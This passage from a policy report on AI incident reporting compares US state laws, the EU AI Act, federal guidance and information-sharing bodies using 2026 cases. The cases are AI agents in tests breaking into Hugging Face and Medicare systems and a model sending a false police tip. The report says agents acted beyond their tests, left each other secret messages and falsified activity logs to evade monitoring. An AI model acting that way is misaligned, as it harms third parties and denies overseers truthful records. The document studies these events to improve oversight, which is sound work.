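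The second-longest delay was in deciding to tell others, which took 29 days in the Medicare case and perhaps ten in Philadelphia. Finding a contact took less time, though it caused much of the embarrassment in Australia. Checking was slow there partly because staff treated the email as a report of a possible flaw and tried to confirm it, although the email also described a break-in that had already happened.

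The final step, action, was quicker than in 1988, when software companies took more than a month to supply some patches. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and halted all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, though it found and shut down one more related copy on 29 July. The shutdown came too late to help Hugging Face, which had already dealt with the attack. Apart from the chance to close the Medicare flaw, the main benefit was that other developers learned what to look for.

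### What a response team or contact list would have saved

An existing response team could have shortened some of these gaps, though seldom the longest one.

In Australia, the Signals Directorate runs the national response team, which takes reports by telephone at any hour. If OpenAI had called it on 10 September, the team would have known five days sooner, and officials would probably not have waited nine days to hear. Five days is a small part of the 88-day delay. A call on 12 August would have informed the team 34 days sooner. OpenAI needed no new contact to make that call, only a decision to report before the investigation was complete. A team that routinely accepts rough first reports might make that decision easier. The documents do not show whether OpenAI considered calling a response team.

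A sharing centre could have helped Hugging Face by matching evidence. If Hugging Face had sent one the technical signs of the attack on 16 July, including the name of OpenAI's server if known by then, OpenAI could have searched for them immediately, which might have saved up to four days. The earlier alerts at OpenAI are a harder problem, because the people who investigated them did not think they had anything to report.

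Philadelphia would have gained least. A body such as MS-ISAC, which serves local governments, could presumably have put Anthropic in touch with the right police official within a day, but the company gave notice within about two weeks of discovery anyway. Google's case has too few dates for an estimate.

Response teams could do more about detection indirectly, by prompting developers to search their own records. Two developers did so after the Hugging Face news, and both found older incidents that nobody had reported. If OpenAI had told other laboratories in confidence on 5 July that agents in a test had taken control of one of its services, Anthropic might have begun its search 16 days earlier. But OpenAI's incident leaders would first have had to recognise that the event was worth mentioning to anyone, which they did not do at the time. A shared list of events worth reporting might have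 helped them more than a list of telephone numbers.

### The developer as cause, witness and keeper of the logs

In most of the 2026 incidents, the AI developer had caused the event, held the only full record of it and was the only party that knew it had happened. In an ordinary network break-in, by contrast, the attacker hides, but the victim's records hold much of the evidence. With a software flaw, the person who finds it, the vendor and the users are usually different people, so a coordinator such as CERT/CC can compare what each of them knows.

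This makes it hard for anyone else to check a developer's account. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry in October that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. The committee had no practical way to test this. A government agency could search its own logs for unusual visitors, but the Philadelphia case suggests it might find little. The false tip there sat among the site's other submissions for weeks without anyone realising that a machine had written it.

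The Medicare record shows the same imbalance. Documents released to the Australian parliament record the minute at which a civil servant opened the email. The account of what happened inside OpenAI in the preceding months comes mainly from the company itself. Its most important entry is a date by which the security team had recorded the breach, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone had noticed it a day or three weeks earlier.

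Fear of lawsuits also gives developers reason to say less than they know. OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack with outside lawyers and retained experts, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. This is normal practice after a breach, but it puts the people who know most under the direction of lawyers, whose job is to limit the company's liability.

On the other hand, the Medicare breach, the visa forms and the false tip would probably never have come to light if the developers had not looked for them and then told the victims. A stricter regime that punished every disclosure could discourage developers from doing this. OpenAI also gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, a role in assessing how its models had behaved. GovAI considers such voluntary investigations useful, but finds that they are limited in scope and leave important questions unanswered.

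Hugging Face is the exception, and its case shows how a second witness can help. It detected the attack itself, had its own evidence and published first. It also received the fastest notice from a developer. OpenAI contacted it within a day of its public notice, and what Hugging Face knew helped to confirm the link. The comparison is weak, because Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff, while the other victims included a public tip line.

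Outside testers could also be second witnesses, since they see part of what happened. The partner in Anthropic's case had built all four of the faulty tests, so if it also worked for other developers, it would have been well placed to warn them. But a tester may share the blame and depends on developers for work, so it has reasons to stay quiet.

When anyone can download a model's weights, even its developer cannot see what the model does when others run it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reports should therefore come from everyone involved in putting a model into use, including the companies that build and run agents based on it. Many of those companies are small, and few will have either the logs or the staff to search 481 million transcripts.

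## Reporting rules for AI developers

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials said the break-in fell below its threshold, which usually requires that somebody has been hurt.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

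California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. Both laws copy California's four kinds of "critical safety incident":

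- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one event. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
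- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

| Rule | First report | What starts the clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
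| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not defined in the Act | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

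In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's law does not define discovery. A developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigators finished, and then take another 15 days to report it. Illinois avoids this problem by starting the reporting period at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as CIRCIA does. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points joined by "or" and has no rule for which applies if they fall on different days.

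A developer's report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Later corrections are optional, whereas CIRCIA requires updates until the incident is over.

The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report, but the laws set no fine for failing to. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.01% of that revenue. NIS2 requires EU states to set the maximum fine for the most important organisations at 2% of annual revenue or higher.

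California and New York each chose a recipient with some relevant experience. California takes AI reports through its cyber response centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which also points to MS-ISAC, the sharing centre for state and local governments. New York's financial regulator has required banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017.

The states may pass reports to other government bodies, but none of the three laws requires a developer to tell any organisation that its model harmed, or requires the state to warn other developers. Developers will learn from the reports mainly through anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

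If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California's limit, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, because its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 14 days after the first deadline and 26 days after the second. But the required report would have gone to a state office, whose staff would then have had to find the right person in Australia.

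Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power also misses much of the danger. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model below the threshold would have no duty to report such a worm. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models, but only from companies that have also trained a frontier model. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it.

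### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the four categories are easy to rule out because the agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

The deception category is harder to apply. METR, an outside research group that examined the incident, found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so it could not easily claim that the test was meant to bring out deception. KQED wrote that the models "were not told to leave the building". But the law also requires the deception to show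 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it does not explain how to measure that. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the breach might meet some parts of the definition but that it is far from clear whether it meets them all. METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have had the best evidence for reporting the breach.

The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. In this case the public already knew about the break-in, so legislators could ask officials about it. If a developer wrongly decides that a secret event falls below the threshold, the state may never find out.

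The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of them triggered the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

### The EU duty and the AI Office's investigation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made that connection in the Hugging Face case on 20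 July, so under the code a report would have been due by 25 July.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report. Fischer and Presta explain that the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The theft of four private code repositories arguably fits none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

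OpenAI reported anyway, and the AI Office opened its investigation because it judged the disclosure insufficient. It could do so because EU rules require developers to supply the relevant information about an incident as well as to report it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines. In California, a short statement filed on time would have met the reporting duty.

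The investigation could discourage other developers from reporting borderline events. Reporting may bring months of questions, while a company that stays quiet can later say the definition was unclear. Silence would not have helped OpenAI much, because Hugging Face had already published its own account. The incentive to stay quiet is stronger when only the developer knows about the event.

### Harm thresholds and cyber thresholds

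According to the findings at the start of SB 53, timely reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The bill's definition of a reportable incident fits that purpose poorly, because three of the four kinds become reportable only after someone has died or been injured, or the damage has passed $1 billion.

Cyber laws require reports much earlier than the state AI laws do. CIRCIA would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality even if it led to no further harm, and NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption. Nobody died in the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the ransom was $4.4 million. If an AI agent had carried it out, the state AI laws would probably not have required its developer to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

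A developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft to the three states until someone is injured. If that takes six months, the thieves can use the model all that time before a report is due. The EU code of practice treats the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days. California's law uses a broader definition of a critical safety incident in its whistleblower protections, which includes thefts that cause property loss, but that definition does not change what the company must report.

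The narrow definition has some advantages. Investigators can usually establish a death more easily than a near miss, and a state office that receives only a few reports can read each one carefully. Legislators also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but the threshold for who must report already excludes most of them, and a form with a few short answers takes little effort to fill in. LawAI similarly calls the definition a very high bar for a duty that is easy to meet.

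The 2025 framework *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers harm that AI systems cause but not attacks on the systems themselves. The state laws cover both. They could require early reports of stolen weights, because security teams already know how to recognise a theft, and keep a higher threshold for reporting AI misbehaviour that is harder to judge.

### The federal voluntary track

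No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test. The White House has relied on public pressure instead. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders as warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The leaders did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules.

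That meeting produced a charter and a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Counted from the meeting, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Because it includes jailbreaks, the process would cover misuse that the October guidance on control incidents leaves out.

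A rule requiring immediate disclosure must still specify which event starts the clock. Hoefer points out that, for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the delay can be measured from several events. Anthropic gave notice one to two weeks after it discovered the tip, but 81 days after the model sent it. Requiring notice within a day of discovery would have cut the 81-day delay by less than a fifth.

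The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the day after the meeting sets up channels for sharing information about control incidents and near misses with those agencies. It also recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that an intruder had taken control of a service on its research network. If its staff had recognised this as a control incident and followed the advice, they would have looked for the cause before restarting.

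The guidance counts control incidents whether or not they harm anyone, so the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would almost certainly qualify. Its definition therefore fits the 2026 incidents best, but no developer has to follow the guidance.

### The November proposal to limit liability

At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. The EconoTimes article mentions no decision. Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

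*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents voluntarily. Officials had reportedly concluded that the old standards for regulatory action discouraged sharing. The post may be unreliable, since it dates the meeting to Saturday 14 November but also calls it "the Thursday meeting". No official text of the advice seems to be public.

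If the account is right, the offer would protect developers less than the 2015 Sharing Act protects companies that share threat indicators. Advice to federal agencies does not bind courts or state attorneys general, and it would not stop a victim from suing. A one-year limit would also repeat the problem of a law that keeps expiring, because a company deciding whether to report an incident near the end of that year would have to guess what the agencies would do after it.

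### GovAI's recommendations and the cyber record

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules. Experience in cybersecurity supports some of them better than others.

The brief would extend the reporting duty to near misses. Utilities reported very little even after NERC extended its standard to attempted break-ins. A broader definition may add few reports if companies can interpret it narrowly, so an AI rule would need concrete examples of what to report. One example could be an agent gaining administrator control of a service outside its test, as happened at OpenAI on 5 July.

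GovAI also recommends that the rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws formally cover internal use already, but their harm threshold excludes nearly all incidents there. Cyber law offers little precedent, because a flaw that a software maker finds before release usually endangers nobody else, whereas an AI agent under test can reach other people's computers. The case for the recommendation therefore rests on the 2026 incidents, which arose during training, testing or internal work. An outside laboratory was running the test in Google's case, so the rules would also need to cover tests that developers commission.

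The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, though the EU rules do not require them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's account of Log4Shell shows how useful such investigations can be, but a government can easily stop them, as the Board's sudden end showed. An AI board would need legal protection from dismissal. Because the developer often holds the only record, it would also need the power to obtain logs, a power the earlier Board lacked.

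Investigators cannot use logs that a company has deleted, so GovAI would also specify what data developers must keep. CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA similarly requires companies to preserve relevant data for two years. Anthropic found an April incident in July only because it still had the transcripts. Keeping transcripts is expensive and can create privacy problems if they include customers' conversations, though transcripts of test runs mostly avoid the privacy problems. Logs can also be misleading. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to deceive testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Ordinary intruders alter logs too, so security teams store copies where intruders cannot reach them.

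Another recommendation, more reliable attribution of agents, would help victims find out whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face might then have known whose agent was responsible on 16 July instead of 20 July. CISA can subpoena Internet providers for their customers' names to deal with a similar problem, but an identifier attached to every test agent could work faster. The identifier would not help against criminals running downloaded models, who would remove it.

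The brief proposes pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. CISA's automated feed declined despite its legal protections, which suggests that safe harbours alone may not achieve much. Developers may respond better to legal protection, because their reports describe their own failures and so carry more legal risk than a list of hostile network addresses. A pilot would at least show whether protection changes what companies report, provided someone counts the reports made before it starts.

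Finally, GovAI wants developers to make plans to fix failures, regulators to check that they carry them out, and lessons to reach the whole industry. Gold Eagle's experience suggests that the first two are necessary, as maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. The state laws are weakest on sharing lessons. An annual summary can reveal patterns, but Anthropic found three incidents within nine days of hearing about OpenAI's, and reading about it the following year would have helped little. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the large developers' own association, acknowledges that managing these risks requires timely notice to the right people. New York could act without a new statute, because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the state's AI office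 consider requiring information after an incident, along with plans for sharing it.

### Objections to broader reporting

One objection is that overlapping rules burden developers. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer has good reason to believe that its model deceived its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside computer, and that the event meets every definition. The developer must report to New York's office and to the Illinois agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its report to the AI Office under the EU code is due on Saturday 6 March, and its report to California is due on Tuesday 16 March. That makes five recipients, but the four in the United States would accept nearly the same half-page report. The energy company in the earlier example owed ten filings to seven recipients. Most of the burden would come from independent investigations and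 searches of old logs, so it is a better argument against some of GovAI's recommendations than against a short first notice.

Near-miss reporting could also produce more reports than a small state office could handle. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. At a hypothetical rate of one near miss per million transcripts, the company would have 481 to report, and at ten per million it would have 4,810. An office with a few staff could handle the first number but not the second. Developers could group similar events into one report, as Gold Eagle tries to do with duplicate flaws, but they would then decide which events were similar.

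Leaks are a more serious concern for detailed reports than for the short statements developers submit now. California's legislature acknowledged that reports could threaten public safety if they became public, and exempted them from public-records requests. Someone who stole a few short statements would learn little about how to defeat a model's safeguards, but a full investigation file would be much more useful to a thief. Hackers have already broken into a CISA system holding security information from chemical plants. Requiring developers to preserve their logs without sending copies to the government avoids creating another store of sensitive records.

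The strongest argument against safe harbours is that they can protect careless companies. Suppose a developer's staff ignore alerts for three weeks, its agent breaks into a hospital, and the company reports it within a day. If the safe harbour covers only the report, regulators can still investigate those three weeks using the company's own messages and logs, but if it covers the incident itself, prompt reporting would excuse the neglect that caused the break-in. CIRCIA protects the report but leaves the company answerable for its conduct. Companies would prefer the broader protection and might report more if they had it, but the hospital's patients would then bear more of the harm from the developer's mistakes.

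## The proposed AI information-sharing centre

State offices that receive AI incident reports have no duty to warn other developers. Before the state reporting laws passed, the White House had proposed a body that might warn them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC, to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, would lead the work in partnership with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

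Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, expected agencies to carry out the AI Action Plan within six to twelve months. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, and gave no date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership without duplicating what companies already had. Andersen said he wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group".

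The twelve months ended in July 2026 without the centre being built, and there seems to have been no announcement about it since. The administration has given similar work to newer bodies. Gold Eagle opened in July. In October the Super Intelligence Force set up subcommittees on working with infrastructure operators and on incident reporting, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear whether officials still want a separate AI-ISAC.

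### What counts as an AI threat

An ordinary ISAC serves one sector, so it is fairly obvious who should join. The AI-ISAC would be the first to serve a technology, and who should join would depend on whether "AI-security threat information" means attacks on AI systems, attacks made with AI, or dangerous behaviour by AI.

| Subject | Example | Who probably knows first | What they could share | Who needs the warning |
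|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Thieves copy a model's weights | The developer or its cloud provider | The thieves' methods and network addresses | Other developers and data centres |
| Attacks made with AI | Criminals have a model write emails that fool hospital staff | The hospital, or the developer whose model they used | Signs of the attack, and the accounts behind it | Hospitals, banks, utilities |
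| Dangerous behaviour by AI | An agent leaves a test and enters a stranger's computers | The developer or an outside tester | The test's design and the agent's logs | The stranger, and anyone running similar tests |

A centre for attacks on AI systems would look most like an existing ISAC, because its members would form something close to a sector and would share familiar technical signs of intruders. Johnson reports that in August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, and defined the sector to include model weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war.

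Almost any organisation could be the victim of an attack made with AI, so the centre would need a way to reach all of them. AI developers would be useful members because they can sometimes see what attackers asked for, but few of the people who need the warning would work for a developer.

Reports of dangerous AI behaviour fit the information-sharing model least well. An agent's logs may contain no hostile network address to block. The useful facts are how the developer set up the test and why its monitoring missed the problem, which a company would rather not tell its rivals. The 2015 Sharing Act may not cover these facts either.

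Officials seem to have had attacks in mind when they proposed the centre. The White House put the recommendation in the part of the Action Plan on protecting infrastructure from cyberattack, a year before the agent incidents of 2026 became public. Cybersecurity Dive gave sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models as examples of what the centre might handle. Nextgov's broader description includes incident reports "tied to AI systems", which could cover a misbehaving agent. A centre limited to Cybersecurity Dive's examples would have had no reason to handle the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

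### Using the existing sector centres

IT-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for technology companies, thinks the government does not need a separate centre for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. A sector centre is useful because its analysts compare all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Federal officials with intelligence about AI-driven attacks can already send it to the existing centres. The IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and the sector centres exchange reports through a national council.

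This is a good argument about attacks made with AI. A bank blocks a malicious email in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and often cannot tell which. If there were a separate AI centre, one bank might report a campaign to it because the emails looked machine-written, while another reported the same campaign to FS-ISAC. Analysts would then be less likely to connect the two reports.

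The IT-ISAC's argument does not cover dangerous behaviour by AI. An existing centre could add the subject, but many of its members would have no use for a developer's test records, and the developer would have to trust every member. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention.

### Three federal hosts

CISA already has a playbook, released in January 2025, that explains how its partners in the JCDC can voluntarily share information on cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. It also explains which protections apply and what CISA will do with the information. CISA prepared the playbook with the help of two exercises in 2024, in which officials and companies rehearsed a response to an AI security incident.

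A developer could use this route without waiting for a new institution, and CISA can reach power stations and hospitals. But the playbook deals with cybersecurity, so it may not cover a model that files false forms on a working website. None of the accounts of the 2026 agent incidents described earlier mentions a developer using this route. CISA has lost many of its staff since January 2025, and its exclusion from the task force makes it a less obvious first contact for an AI company.

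CAISI is better placed to learn what a new model can do. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the three companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Developers give the centre versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see abilities that the safeguards can hide.

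Its testers can call on specialists elsewhere in government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. This is a strong arrangement for checking a report, but the published descriptions are about testing and do not explain how the centre would warn a water company or a competing developer.

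The White House's June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which created Gold Eagle, has the NSA director use classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The chosen operators would get some time to prepare, but other operators would depend on what officials decided to release.

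Gold Eagle's membership is the closest to what the Action Plan described because, according to Carrier Management (2026), it includes AI developers and providers of essential services. But Gold Eagle has no published role in reporting that a model has become unusually good at finding flaws. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that officials will have to reconcile Gold Eagle with existing sector-specific sharing bodies. Adding an AI-ISAC would make that harder.

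### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the large developers, already runs a private information exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had first tested the idea by telling researchers at the other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic planned to publish and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

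The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission.
- "Capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to act autonomously.

This scope is wider than anything the federal hosts clearly offer, because it includes dangerous capabilities even when no attack has occurred. Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. Its lawyers designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the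 arrangement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members would enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult under any wording, because once engineers know that a method works, it is hard to prove that it influenced a later product.

Little public information exists about how Frontier Model Forum members have used its information-sharing arrangement. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance on requests that could help with cyber or biological attacks. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not published how many reports members sent, how many companies sent them or how quickly anyone acted. The publication list on its website, as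 saved in September, showed no later progress report.

In April 2026 OpenAI confirmed that Forum members were using the exchange to share information about adversarial distillation, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which can transfer the abilities without the safeguards. US officials estimated that Silicon Valley was losing billions of dollars a year to it. Members had a safety reason to cooperate and also a commercial one, since the practice takes customers from all of them. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a member would report something embarrassing about itself.

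The July break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to the agreement for 16 months, and it covered autonomous action by models. But OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, so in the best-documented case so far, a member seems to have learned what it needed from the news rather than from the exchange. Members may have shared other things privately, and the exchange could not have passed on what OpenAI's staff had not yet understood.

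The Forum wants the government to add AI to existing channels instead of building a new one. Its executive director told a House subcommittee in June that this would be faster and more effective (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information given voluntarily to an agency could become public. In its May brief, the Forum argued that near misses belong in voluntary exchanges, because a very broad duty to report would discourage companies from sharing early signs. Members would also hold back if joining an exchange could itself trigger a duty to report.

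Utilities' caution towards E-ISAC supports that last concern. But the Forum's members are the companies a reporting law would bind, so its preference for voluntary sharing deserves somewhat less weight. The brief also recommends deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. OpenAI gave much the same reason for waiting 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Three members of the Forum are now planning another body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch it around the end of 2026 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying auditors. Its model is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had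 first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support within the administration. The planned body resembles the parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid.

### Comparing the hosts

| Host | Who joins | What protects the sender | Who pays | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI-ISAC | Undecided | 2015 Sharing Act, where it applies | Undecided | Infrastructure operators, under the Action Plan |
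| Existing ISACs | Firms in each sector | Sharing Act and members' contracts | Mostly members | Members, and other sectors through their centres |
| CISA's playbook | JCDC partners | Sharing Act, where it applies | Federal government | Partners, then the public through advisories |
| CAISI | Developers with testing agreements | Terms of each agreement | Federal government | Government agencies |
| Gold Eagle | Developers and infrastructure operators | Sharing Act and terms of participation, with gaps | Federal government | Makers of the flawed software, through VINCE |
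| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Private contract | Members | The other five |

Four of the six hosts rely at least partly on the Sharing Act, which is due to expire on 11 December. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that the associations seeking the Act's renewal now cite AI threats. The Forum's private contract has the advantage that it would remain in force if the Act expired, but it cannot stop anyone outside the six companies from suing one of them.

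Government funding and industry funding both carry some risk. The federal government ended two decades of support for MS-ISAC within seven months. The large AI developers could easily fund a centre, but its staff would then depend on the companies whose failures they might have to report. A mix of the two would help, with developers paying a fixed share that they could not withdraw after an unwelcome warning.

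### A dangerous capability in an unreleased model

The hosts differ most clearly when a developer has bad news that no law requires it to share. Suppose a developer's testers find on Monday 1 February 2027 that an unreleased model takes over a common brand of water-pump controller in seven of ten attempts on test equipment. None of the company's earlier models had ever succeeded. The model did what the testers asked and nobody has been hurt, so this is not a control incident, and the state laws would probably not require a report.

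The company knows that a model can do this, which flaws in the controllers it used, and how the testers got it to succeed. Different readers need different parts of this information, and a single document containing all of it would be instructions for repeating what the model did.

| Reader | Needs to know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the controller | The flaws | How the developer trained or instructed the model |
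| Water utilities | Which controllers are at risk and how to protect them | How the attack works |
| Other developers | Whether their own models have the skill | The flaws, and the training that produced the skill |
| Government testers | What the model does when they try it | A copy of the model |

Suppose the developer uses the Forum's agreement.

1. On Tuesday its safety team asks the lawyers whether it may describe the result to competitors. Since the rules on antitrust and export controls are unclear, the answer takes until Friday.
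2. The team tells the other five members that a model has acquired a dangerous skill against industrial equipment. They want to check, but they cannot use the unreleased model. They can only test their own.
3. To do that they need the test. A test good enough to reveal the skill includes much of what an attacker would need to bring it out.
4. Two members find that their models succeed in one or two attempts out of ten. They add safeguards within days, because the models run on their own servers.
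5. The controller's maker and the water utilities hear nothing, because the exchange is for members only.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who receive the test. If ten people at each of the five companies have it, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the utilities are ready, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. With two people at each company, it falls to about 10%. The developer could reduce it further by giving the test to one trusted outside evaluator, who would run it on every member's models and tell each company only its own result.

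Now suppose Homeland Security has built the AI-ISAC that the Action Plan described, with CAISI checking reports and CISA sending warnings.

1. On Monday the developer calls CAISI, with which it has a testing agreement.
2. By Wednesday government testers are using the model on the developer's own servers, so no copy leaves the company. They reproduce the result the following week.
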